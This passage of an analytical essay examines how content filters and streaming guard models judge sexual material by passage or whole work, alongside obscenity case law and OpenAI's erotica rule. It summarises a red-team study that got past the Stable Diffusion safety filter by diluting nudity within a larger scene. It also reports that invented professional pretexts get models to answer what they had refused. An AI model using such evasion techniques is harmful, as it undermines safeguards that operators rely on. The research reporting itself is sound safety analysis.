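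A severity rating still applies to the message, not the whole work. Suppose the writer gets the farm story in ten 500-word instalments. The explicit scene is 3% of the story but 30% of the instalment that contains it. If she then asks the model to rewrite just that scene, the answer is entirely explicit. A filter that judges each answer by itself will probably treat the rewritten scene more harshly than the complete story, even though the scene plays the same role in the plot.

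### Images and video

Image filters also differ in the unit they judge. A body-part detector judges regions of the picture. NudeNet, a widely used open-source example, draws boxes around parts of the body and labels each one, with separate labels for covered and exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals. The operator then decides which labels, at what confidence, should block the picture. A rule that blocks any picture with exposed breasts treats a pornographic photograph, Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* and a diagram for a cancer clinic alike, even when the detector labels all three correctly.

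Other classifiers judge the picture as a whole. The filter released in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, turned each image into a list of numbers that represented its content. It compared that list with stored lists for 17 unwanted concepts and blocked the image if its list was too similar to any of them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out that the concepts were sexual and found a way past the filter. They asked for a street scene with an explicit picture on a billboard. The rest of the scene diluted the nudity in the image's list of numbers, much as harmless paragraphs dilute an explicit passage under the mean rule.

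A detector that examined each region would probably have caught the billboard, but it would also have caught a nude on the wall in a photograph of a museum gallery. Both pictures have something explicit in a small area, and they differ only in the purpose of the rest of the image.

Microsoft's severity definitions for images are stricter about art than its definitions for text. Microsoft rates nudity in artwork as low but "soft nudity in artwork" as medium, although the second sounds milder. Sex in artwork is high, in the same list as hard-core pornography. One of Hokusai's erotic prints would therefore be high, while a paragraph in a novel that described the same couple might be low. The definitions include no reason for this difference, but there may be a sensible one, since a picture shows a sexual act to people who never learn who made it or why.

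Context that decided a case in court may never reach an image filter. The Third Circuit thought the Safer Sex Institute's drawings of erect penises were obviously instructions because of the text beside them. Microsoft's definitions count images about "sexual wellness" as safe, but a classifier that receives only a drawing has to recognise the subject from the drawing alone. In a 2023 investigation for the *Guardian*, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested such tools on a US National Cancer Institute picture of a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's tool rated the picture as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it as explicit nudity. One picture can't establish an error rate, but it is hard to think of a clearer example of a medical image.

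A video filter usually works on a sample of still frames. At one frame per second, a two-hour film produces 7,200 frames, and a four-minute love scene accounts for 240 of them, or 3.3%. If one flagged frame is enough to block the film, the filter follows the maximum rule. Amazon's Rekognition service returns its labels with timestamps, and the customer decides whether to cut a scene, blur it or reject the entire film. Sampling once per second can also miss brief images, since one shown for half a second has only a 50% chance of appearing in the sample. And a still from a childbirth scene may look much like one from pornography if the classifier gets neither the sound nor the preceding frames.

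### OpenAI's rule on erotica

Applying written policies requires more context than any of these methods can supply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, forbids the company's models to produce erotica in text, audio or images except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on erotica, though each refers to small unspecified edits.

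The exceptions resemble the serious-value part of the *Miller* test, but the Spec does not define how much of an answer to consider when deciding whether a context is artistic. In one of its two examples, a user asks what happens when a penis enters a vagina, and the model should explain the biology. In the other, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write one without explicit detail, because including it would break the rule.

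If all fiction counted as art, the explicit train story would have been allowed. "Artistic" must therefore mean something narrower, perhaps that the sexual detail serves some purpose beyond arousal. That would bring the rule close to the Canadian "internal necessities" test, under which sexual material must be essential to a wider artistic purpose. But the train story is a request for only a sex scene, so it is weak evidence of how the rule applies to a long story with one explicit scene that nobody asked for. A model could reasonably treat the farm story as an artistic context. It could also end the scene before the sex begins, which would remove only some of the 150 words, far less than when a filter withholds all 5,000.

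The Spec also makes an exception for text that the user supplies. The model may translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar, even if it would normally refuse to write such a text. It must not add forbidden material or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a translation adds little risk of harm when the user already has the text. So the writer could paste in her own explicit scene and ask the model to fix the commas, but the model might not be allowed to write the same scene for her, even if the wording would be identical.

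The Spec prohibits some content whatever the context. A model may not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even to someone who says it is for historical research. OpenAI puts such recipes in a "restricted" category and erotica in a "sensitive" one. This distinction is sensible because a reader can follow a recipe, like the email-hacking instructions in FineHarm, just as well when it appears in a novel.

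An example about extremism shows how much OpenAI expects a model to consider context. A user asks for a sample of propaganda that insults an ethnic group and for an explanation of why it does harm. An answer may include a slogan if it labels the slogan as propaganda and criticises it, but giving the same slogan with only a bland remark about its history is a violation. A filter that scored only the slogan would have to treat both answers the same.

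None of this proves that the models follow the Spec, which OpenAI calls an outline of *intended* behaviour. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, a user complained that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October 2025 that adults would get erotica. ChatGPT's answer is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, because a chatbot has no special access to its maker's future decisions.

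The adult mode did not arrive either. OpenAI had been exploring a "grown-up mode" since users and developers asked for one in response to the first Model Spec, in May 2024. After Altman's announcement, the company delayed the feature twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan under pressure from its own staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company put the project on hold "indefinitely" amid concerns about the risks to society and to its reputation. In September, A Crítica still reported no launch date.

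An adult mode would have made context matter less for some users, since a service that lets adults read erotica has little reason to judge whether a sex scene is art. Without one, novelists have to rely entirely on the artistic exception. OpenAI has tightened its rules for younger users. In December 2025 it added principles for people aged 13 to 17 that require the model to refuse sexualised role-play in which the user takes part.

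### What reaches the filter

Following the Spec's rule requires facts about an answer that the answer itself may not contain. The next table shows which of these facts could be available to each kind of safeguard. The last column assumes a system that receives the whole conversation and some information about the user's account.

| | Word list | Answer alone | Request and answer | Conversation and account |
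|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the text medical advice?** | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| **Does the scene belong to a longer story?** | No | Only if the story is in the answer | Only if the story is in either | Yes, if the user wrote or pasted it there |
| **Did the user supply the words?** | No | No | Yes, if they are in the request | Yes, if they are in the conversation |
| **Is the user an adult?** | No | No | Rarely | Perhaps, from an age check or estimate |

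The model that writes the answer normally receives the conversation as well, so it is better placed to apply an artistic exception than a classifier that receives only the answer. The model might write an explicit scene because earlier chapters make its purpose clear, and the output filter might block the scene because it doesn't have those chapters. The writer would then be refused a scene that the service's own policy allows.

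Giving the filter everything the model has would not fully solve the problem, because the additional context comes mostly from the user, who may invent it. Anybody can say that a scene is for a novel. Courts worried about publishers who put a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf of a pornographic book, and adding a sentence to a prompt is even easier. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work by Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025), which found that a model that refuses a sensitive question often answers it when the user adds a plausible professional reason. This flexibility helps users who lie about their profession as much as those who tell the truth.

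Nine finished chapters are better evidence than a bare claim to be a novelist, because they are harder to fake. They are not conclusive, since a language model can produce nine chapters of filler in a few minutes. But the filter can still check whether the scene has anything to do with the chapters, which is how judges answered the same concern about sham publications.

### How often the systems get it wrong

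In the largest recent experiment on how models handle controversial books, the models almost never refused to answer. Yu and colleagues chose 200 challenged books, which people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, and matched them by period and genre with 200 that had no record of such requests. They put 17 questions about each book to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected the 40,800 answers in February 2026. The models refused 30 times (0.07%), and 27 of those refusals concerned challenged books.

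The prompts were questions about books, such as what a novel was about or whether a 14-year-old should read it, and none was a request to write a sexual scene. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a filter would stop the farm story. It is also compatible with novelists' complaints, because a model that discusses *Lolita* can still refuse to write a love scene between two adults.

Warning phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of the models' answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of their answers about the other books. The gap was smallest for Claude, at 8.4 percentage points, and largest for Gemini, at 15.3. Yu and colleagues conclude that models now handle sensitive but legal material with warnings instead of refusals.

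That conclusion rests on counting warnings by searching the answers for set phrases, including the word "explicit", a method somewhat like the C4 blocklist. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them, so the search mostly worked as intended. But such a phrase can be a warning or simply part of an accurate answer. The widest gap, 19 points, came from a prompt that asked why a book had been challenged, and a correct answer would have to mention explicit scenes if parents had objected to them. The gap was 2.7 points when the prompt asked only for a plot summary.

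The published averages also don't match. Every model answered every question about every book, so the average gap should be the same across the 17 questions as across the six models, but it is about 9 points for the questions and 11 for the models. The direction of the result is probably right, since it holds for all six models, but its size is less certain than the reported decimal places imply.

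Yu and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are. Sexual content came up in 87.5% of answers about those books, but the researchers estimate that about 65% of the books contain any. They attribute the gap to a learned stereotype that links challenged books with sex.

Their figures for the other 200 books better fit another explanation, that the models bring up sex too readily about books in general. By their estimate, only about 5% of those books contain sexual content, but 44.5% of the answers about them mentioned it. The models overshot by nearly 40 points for these books, compared with about 22 points for challenged books. As a result, the gap between the two groups was 43 points in the answers, smaller than the real gap of 60. Part of the excess may also be harmless, because an answer that assures a parent there is no sexual content still mentions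 it.

These are errors in talking about books. For an output filter, the more useful figure would be the share of acceptable novels, health leaflets or coming-out stories that it blocks. The C4 audit comes closest to measuring this for gay and lesbian subjects, but it concerns a word list from 2019 that no longer represents the best classifiers. Its figures also don't show how often a service will stop a novelist today.

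Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, and a larger test gives a more reliable result. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of sexual-health leaflets has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake. A clinic that tries 300 leaflets and sees no wrongful block can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If it tries 30 and sees none, the true rate could easily be 5%, because a filter with that rate would pass all 30 about one time in five. The leaflets must also be typical of what the clinic will publish, and results on leaflets are weak evidence of how the filter treats love scenes.

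Testing a filter on fiction is harder because somebody must first decide which stories are acceptable. If a filter blocks 20 of 300 stories, two readers with different views of the artistic exception could report different false-positive rates. An operator who wants a meaningful rate has to decide before testing whether to judge each story by the passage or as a whole. Otherwise, the labels will contain the disagreement that the test was supposed to resolve.

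### The district that asked ChatGPT

In 2023, the Mason City school district in Iowa had one summer to comply with Senate File 496, the state's new ban on books that describe a sex act. The district's assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, said that staff could not feasibly read every library book. They listed commonly challenged titles, dropped from the list those challenged for reasons other than sex, and asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district withdrew 19 books, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

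The district had copied its question faithfully from the statute. The legal test concerned a single description, so district staff did not need to know what *Beloved* was about or why the description was there. If it was wrong to leave out the rest of the novel, that was a problem with the law.

Another problem with the method was that the staff gave ChatGPT only the books' titles, so it could not search the texts for the passage. It had to rely on its training data, which might include parts of each book but would certainly include reviews, summaries and news of earlier attempts to ban it. Yu and colleagues point out that models learn from such material which titles are controversial. The district had already chosen the books for their reputation, and that reputation could also help to produce the answer "yes".

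One of the 17 prompts in the later experiment was fairly close to the district's question: it asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes in a book. With that prompt, warnings were slightly more common for unchallenged books than for challenged ones, by 1.5 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment used newer models and counted warnings, not correct answers, but it gives no reason to think that asking about explicit scenes is a good way to tell the two groups apart.

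That August, *Popular Science* asked ChatGPT which of the district's 19 titles had explicit or sexual scenes. ChatGPT named only four. It described six others as having mature themes but not necessarily explicit content, and the remaining nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. The magazine's wording was different from the district's, which may explain some of the gap, since a book can describe a sex act in a sentence without being explicit about it. But no one could settle the matter from ChatGPT's answers without reading the books.

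## Judging a text that is still being written

The whole-work rule requires a complete text. A court has the complete novel, and a filter that checks finished answers has the complete answer. But most chat services show a text while the model is still writing it. At token *t*, a streaming filter has only the prompt *x* and the prefix *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, because the model has not picked the later tokens yet.

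A better classifier would not solve this problem. Suppose the farm story has reached the end of the auctioneer's scene. In one version, the next paragraph reveals that he spent the night finding out the lowest bid the family would accept. In another, the story drops the auction and becomes a string of sex scenes. A judge who applied the whole-work rule might allow the first story and condemn the second. But the two are identical so far, so a filter has to treat them the same way, however well it understands fiction. Stopping the text would wrongly block the first story, while letting it run would show readers of the second material that the policy forbids.

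### Hold, withdraw or interrupt

An operator can hold an answer until it is complete, show it and withdraw it later, or judge the partial text as it grows. These options differ most for long texts. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 130 seconds to write the 6,500-token farm story.

| | Wait for the first words | Exposure to a forbidden scene | What the filter can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold until complete** | 130 seconds, plus the check | None | The whole story |
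| **Show, then withdraw** | Almost none | The whole scene, for about a minute | The whole story |
| **Judge prefixes** | Almost none, or a short buffer | From nothing to several sentences | The story so far |

Full-output moderation holds the answer until it is complete, which allows a filter to apply the whole-work rule. The wait hardly matters for a two-sentence reply, but few people would want to wait two minutes for a longer one. The operator also pays to finish generating texts that the filter then rejects.

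If the system shows the story as the model writes it and withdraws it if it fails the final check, the writer doesn't have to wait and the filter can still judge the whole text. But the auctioneer's scene comes near the middle, so it has been on her screen for about a minute before that check can start, and she may have copied it. If the filter wrongly rejects an acceptable story, the story disappears while she is reading it.

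A guard that checks an answer as it is being written can stop a bad one early, though some of it may still get through. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes one such guard. In an example from the paper, a user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight, and the guard raises its first alarm at token 105, after the user has received four suggestions.

### Buffers and late signals

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes two streaming modes for the OpenAI models on Azure. In the default mode, the service collects a chunk of text in a buffer and runs the filter on it before the user sees any of it. The service then either releases the chunk or blocks it and ends the answer.

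In this mode, the writer of the farm story would keep the chunks before the auctioneer's scene, a little under half of the story, and get nothing after them. If she had changed only the delivery setting and requested the story in one piece, she would normally have received no text at all.

In the asynchronous mode, the service sends each token immediately and runs the filter in parallel. It stops the stream when the filter finds a violation, but Microsoft guarantees only that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. The auctioneer's 150-word scene is perhaps 850 characters long, so all of it could be on screen before the signal arrives. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a later guide, recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous one for creative writing assistants. It makes developers responsible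 for removing text that users have already seen.

Even when its signal comes late, the filter has judged an unfinished text, because it does not wait for the ending. How far back it reads also matters. In Microsoft's sample, a short answer to the question "What is color?", the second check starts again from the beginning of the answer. A filter that did this throughout a long story would judge a scene together with everything before it. If each check covered only the newest chunk, the filter would judge each chunk on its own and so follow the isolated-passage rule.

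Amazon's cloud service offers much the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* credits the buffered mode with "better accuracy" because the filter scans every chunk before the user gets it. Better accuracy here means that less unwanted content gets through, not that the filter makes fewer mistakes about a passage's role in a story, because neither mode supplies the rest of the story.

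### Running a whole-text classifier on prefixes

The simplest way to judge prefixes is to rerun a classifier built for finished answers as the text grows, but this works badly. Li and colleagues, who built the FineHarm dataset, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify complete answers. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones, but about 37% when they used it on growing prefixes.

The F1 score, which Chen and colleagues also used for long texts, combines two measures. Precision *P* is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall *R* is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags. Then

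F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose 120 answers are harmful, and a filter flags 100 answers, 90 of them correctly. Its precision (*P*) is 0.90, its recall (*R*) is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.82. Many papers multiply the F1 score by 100. A high F1 on finished answers is weak evidence of how a classifier behaves partway through them.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with a streaming false positive rate, the share of safe answers that a guard flags at any point while they are being written. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored an F1 of 95.3 on complete answers in one of their tests. When the researchers ran it after every sentence of the same kind of answer, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at least once. The measure applies the maximum rule to time instead of space, because an answer has to pass every check.

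Training a guard on unfinished text helps. The researchers trained their own guard this way and had the service hold back one sentence at a time, so that the guard could check it while the model wrote the next. Averaged over five tests, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Some false alarms are probably unavoidable. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guards tend to block "sensitive but benign content" partly because they can't see the text that comes next.

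### Counting harmful tokens

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scores every token as it arrives. The monitor takes the prompt and the prefix and gives the newest token a score *c*ᵢ for how much it contributes to a harmful answer. If the score reaches a threshold θ, the token counts as harmful. The service ends the answer once there are *k* such tokens:

stop at *t* if the number of tokens *i* ≤ *t* with *c*ᵢ ≥ θ is at least *k*

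This is a count rule applied to an unfinished text. During training, however, the monitor also gets information about the finished one. The training formula has three parts:

*L* = α*L*(tokens) + (1 − α)*L*(whole answer) + β*L*(consistency)

The first part penalises wrong scores for individual tokens, using FineHarm's labels. The second penalises a wrong verdict on the complete answer, which a separate component gives after the last token. The third, the consistency term, links the two. The weights α and β set the balance. After training, the researchers remove the separate component, because in use there is no complete answer for it to judge. They expect the token scores to still reflect some of what the monitor learned from it about how answers tend to continue.

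Some evidence suggests that they do. One test answer condemns poaching, then shifts at the word "However" to a guide for would-be poachers, and the monitor detected the shift before the guide began.

The monitor did well on short answers. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers, was between 95.6 and 97.9 for the three sizes of monitor. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens, or about 75 words into an answer of typical length for the dataset. It still has to follow a harmless answer to the end. Raising *k* made the flags more reliable but let more harmful answers through. Precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

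The researchers tried values of *k* from 1 to 10, which would be very small for a long story. If the monitor wrongly marks one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others, with *k* = 10 it will almost never stop a harmless 400-word answer, but it will stop about 12% of harmless stories the length of the farm story.

The count also never goes down. If the auctioneer's scene uses up the ten permitted tokens in its first few sentences, a later paragraph could not restore them, even if the service let the model write one.

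### Finding the first unsafe point

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard, tries to detect when an answer becomes unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the developers found that point in their training data, although they had labels only for complete answers.

The Qwen3Guard team took an answer already labelled unsafe and cut it off after each token. Several language models then continued each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classified the completed versions. This first test flagged a prefix if at least 85% of its completions were classified as unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy.

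That test alone would flag too many harmless tokens, since some models drift into harmful content from almost any starting point. So a second, larger model, which saw only the prefix and was told not to guess what came next, also had to judge it unsafe. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. The developers labelled every token before the boundary safe, and gave the boundary token and every later one the label of the complete answer.

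The guard classifies each token as the model writes it and raises a flag after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row. An operator can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose one, which treats it as safe. To test the timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 answers. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. The guard's F1 scores were about two points lower than those of the version that reads finished answers.

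The method allows for context at one stage, because the developers looked for a boundary only in answers labelled unsafe or controversial. An explicit scene in a novel labelled safe would therefore be labelled safe too. But their category for sexual content covers "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals", and few love stories would fall outside it. Once an answer has a boundary, every later token is labelled unsafe, whatever its content.

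### Forecasting the rest

The third approach makes a forecast of the finished text the target. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the risk of a prefix as the expected harmfulness of its likely continuations:

*V*(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ) = E[ *J*(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ + *z*) ], with *z* drawn from *q*

Here *z* is a possible continuation, *q* is the distribution of plausible continuations, and *J* is a safety judge that scores the completed answer from 0 to 1. E is the average over continuations, weighted by probability. An answer that starts "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a guard that looks for the first unsafe point might pass it. The answer's expected harmfulness is still high because most ways of finishing it are dangerous.

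Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the researchers estimated it by sampling. For each chosen prefix, four language models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, each wrote four continuations. Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the 16 completed answers, and the average became the training target:

*v* = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*₁₆) / 16

If 12 completions score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. For the last token of an answer, the target is the whole answer's actual label.

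The resulting monitor, StreamGuard, learned to predict these targets directly, so it does not write continuations while a user waits. Each decision takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds. By default, StreamGuard flags an answer when two consecutive prefixes score above 0.5.

That default contains a judgement about costs. Let *p* be the chance that the finished text will be unacceptable, *a* the cost of showing an unacceptable text and *b* the cost of stopping an acceptable one. If the service had to decide at once, it should stop when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means when

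*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If stopping a good story is as bad as showing a bad one, a filter should stop the text when *p*, the probability that the story is bad, exceeds 0.5. An operator who thinks stopping a good story is four times worse should wait until *p* exceeds 0.8. For bomb instructions, a threshold of 0.01 might be too high.

Kavumba and colleagues compared their largest model with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, using the same 813 answers:

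| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| **F1 on unsafe answers** | 97.5 | 95.9 |
| **Unsafe answers missed** | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| **Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence** | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| **Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged** | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The first two rows show the same finding twice because all 813 answers are unsafe. No flag can be wrong, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall. The last row comes from a different test, which uses harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones. StreamGuard's figure varied by about 0.3 points between training runs, so the two guards are level on that test.

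The results also depended on how the researchers combined the 16 scores. Using the highest score instead of the average, so that one bad continuation was enough, reduced misses to 3.8% but raised wrongful flags on the look-alikes to 6.8%. Using the lowest score raised misses to 8.6% and reduced wrongful flags to 4.1%. The same choice between the maximum and the mean arises when scoring windows of text, but here it applies to possible continuations.

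### Gaps in the tests

In 91% of the 813 answers, the first unsafe sentence is the opening one. The test therefore measures how quickly a guard reacts to an answer that starts badly, and provides little evidence of how it would handle a story that runs for 2,400 words before anything explicit happens. A flag before the unsafe sentence also counts as on time, so a guard that flagged every answer at the first token would get a perfect score, and only the look-alike test would reveal the problem.

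Other papers on guards also report early detection. Of the unsafe answers it caught, the guard in *PGuard* (2026) flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their length. A guard can flag an answer early because it correctly predicts the rest or only because the prompt looks unsafe.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a test of whether a guard can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one to the same prompt. Its developers made 332 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer turns harmful partway through and the other never does. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the first. The base version of their guard did this for 13.9% of pairs. Its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the guard so rarely told the two answers apart. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of wrongful flags came within the first three tokens of the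 answer, when the guard had almost nothing but the prompt to judge. The developers then trained the guard further to make it attend to the answer.

The farm story has the opposite problem because its prompt is innocent. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, since only those led to unsafe answers in their data. StreamGuard therefore had no training examples of an answer that turned explicit after an innocent prompt.

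None of these tests measures how well a guard handles long fiction. The headline scores for the Streaming Content Monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard also combine many kinds of harm, so a guard could score well by catching text about weapons and hacking while stopping half of all love scenes.

### The paragraph after the scene

The swindle version of the farm story shows what forecasting can and cannot do. Suppose nothing sets the explicit scene apart from any other until the next paragraph, when the sister falls asleep and the auctioneer writes her family's lowest price in his notebook. A judge who considered the scene's role in the finished story could allow it.

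The Streaming Content Monitor would probably stop the story within a few sentences of the scene's start, long before the notebook. Qwen3Guard-Stream would probably stop it too, at least in strict mode, because it was trained to classify whether the text so far is unsafe. StreamGuard is at least designed to take account of what might come next.

Whether that helps depends on the judge *J*. Every completed version includes the prefix, and therefore the scene. If *J* flags any story with an explicit scene, all 16 completions score 1 whether or not the notebook appears. Forecasting then gives the same verdict as the isolated-passage rule but takes much more computation. The researchers' judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode, would probably behave this way because it defines sexual content broadly.

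Suppose *J* applies the whole-work rule and accepts the scene only if the plot uses it. If 12 of the 16 continuations return to the auction and use the night in the plot, the risk is 4/16, or 0.25, and the story goes on. If only three do, the risk is 13/16, or about 0.81, and the service stops the story. The model might have gone on to write the notebook paragraph, but the forecast reflects what four other models usually write. The service is therefore more likely to stop a story with a surprising plot than one with a conventional plot. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about 19% of the stories stopped at that score would have been acceptable.

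A forecast can also stop a text that contains nothing objectionable. Suppose the sister has only followed the auctioneer up the stairs, the policy forbids explicit scenes, and 10 of 16 continuations include one. The estimated risk is about 0.63, so the service stops the story, although it might have skipped to the next morning without an explicit scene. The isolated-passage rule was never this strict, because it applied to passages that had already been written, like the one marked for the jurors in *Bennett*.

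Forecasting the verdict on the finished text is still the right method for an operator who has to act immediately and has a judge that reads in context, because the forecast is the best available substitute for the actual verdict. But the operator can get the actual verdict by letting the model finish, so the case for forecasting depends on how much harm would come from waiting or from showing the text in the meantime. For a sex scene between adults, neither seems very harmful.

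### One instalment of *Ulysses*

American courts once had to judge part of a novel that its author had not finished. *The Little Review*, a small magazine run by Margaret Anderson and Jane Heap, began printing James Joyce's *Ulysses* in instalments in 1918. The July and August 1920 issue included part of the "Nausicaa" episode, in which Leopold Bloom masturbates on a beach while watching a woman lean back to see fireworks. John Sumner, secretary of the New York Society for the Suppression of Vice, brought a complaint.

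The editors' lawyer, John Quinn, argued that the writing would puzzle or disgust readers rather than corrupt them. In February 1921, three judges in New York convicted both women and fined them $50 each. The magazine stopped printing the novel.

The judges could not have applied the whole-work rule to *Ulysses* because Joyce was still working on the last episodes, and the complete book did not appear until February 1922. Like a streaming filter, they had an explicit passage, some of the text before it and no ending. Twelve years after their ruling, Judge Woolsey had the finished novel and cleared it.

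The comparison is imperfect because the editors chose where an instalment began and ended, and sold it in an issue that a reader could buy alone. A court that treats a magazine as one work, as the Fifth Circuit later did with *Playboy* and *Penthouse*, could have judged the whole issue. A filter that checks the farm story at token 3,300 may instead have text that stops in the middle of a sentence.

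The conviction also did not stop Joyce from finishing the book, so other judges could later see what the episode was for. When a service ends an answer at the auctioneer's scene, the model never writes the notebook paragraph. Nobody knows how the story would have turned out, so a writer who complains cannot point to the ending that would have justified the scene, and the operator cannot count the case as a mistake.

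### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that stops expression before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. One reason, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), is that "it is always difficult to know in advance what an individual will say." The case arose after Chattanooga refused to let the musical *Hair* use its municipal theatre.

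The Supreme Court has nevertheless let states require film-makers to submit films before showing them, on conditions set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without first sending it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the licensing procedure lacked three safeguards. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before a court has ruled must be brief, last for a fixed period and only preserve the existing situation. A court must also make a prompt final decision.

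Like *Roth*, *Freedman* does not bind a private company, and a filter works in seconds where Maryland's procedure could take months. A more basic difference is that a filter that stops a prefix acts before the text is complete. Maryland's censors acted before publication, but they could watch the complete film. A service that holds a finished answer for checking is in the same position and can apply the whole-work rule.

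*Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980) is a closer parallel to forecasting. Texas law let a judge forbid a cinema to show obscene films in future because it had shown some in the past, before any court had examined the new films. The Supreme Court held this to be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Texas judge would have been predicting from one cinema's record, while StreamGuard predicts from how language models usually continue similar text, which is even weaker evidence about the particular writer.

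The safeguards in *Freedman* suggest a better way to use a streaming monitor, at least for sexual content. When the monitor flags the farm story, the service could briefly pause the display while the model finishes writing out of sight. A second filter could then judge the complete story and release it unless it clearly broke the policy.

At 50 tokens a second, the writer would wait about 65 seconds in the middle of the story. If the monitor flagged 2% of such stories, the average delay would be 1.3 seconds, compared with 130 seconds if the service held every story until it was complete. The operator would also pay to generate the endings of some stories that the second filter then rejected. That filter would have to recognise why the notebook matters. The tests that hid harmful passages in long texts give little reason to assume that current guard models can do this.

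## Content that is unlawful whatever surrounds it

With some material, the wrong is that one part exists at all, so no ending could change the verdict and there is no reason to wait for the end before judging it. The clearest example is a sexual image of a real child, and American law does not apply the whole-work rule to it.

### *Ferber* and the harm to the child

Paul Ferber ran a Manhattan bookshop that specialised in sexual material. After he sold two films to an undercover police officer, New York charged him under two laws on sexual performances by children under 16, only one of which required proof that the films were obscene. The jury acquitted him under that law and convicted him under the other. New York's highest court overturned the conviction, partly because a law without an obscenity test could apply to medical and educational works.

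In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), Justice Byron White wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion upholding New York's child pornography law. He explained that the *Miller* test did not fit because whether a work as a whole appeals to prurient interest has no bearing on whether making it harmed a child. Producing a picture can require abuse even if the picture is not patently offensive. A work with serious literary or scientific value may also contain the worst material of this kind, and White quoted a New York legislator who said that this value is irrelevant to the abused child.

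White argued that the harm comes from making and trading the images. Producing them involves abusing a child, the images are a permanent record of that abuse, circulating them hurts the child again, and selling them gives producers a reason to make more. This harm is the same when the picture appears in a book of literary merit. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, and the material "need not be considered as a whole".

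White also thought the rule would restrict artists little, because a film-maker could cast an adult who looked younger. The judges in *Friede* had reasoned similarly about *An American Tragedy*, but White's rule restricts authors much less. *Ferber* would not apply to Dreiser's passages, because it covers only live performances and visual reproductions of them, such as photographs and films. Other depictions and written descriptions remain constitutionally protected unless they are obscene.

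The rule is not quite absolute. White left room for challenges in individual cases, and Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, would have protected images that had serious value in themselves. Nudity alone does not put a picture in the category, so a judge may need a caption or the rest of a series to tell whether a photograph is clinical. But if the image is a record of abuse, the material around it cannot make it lawful.

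### Images made without a child

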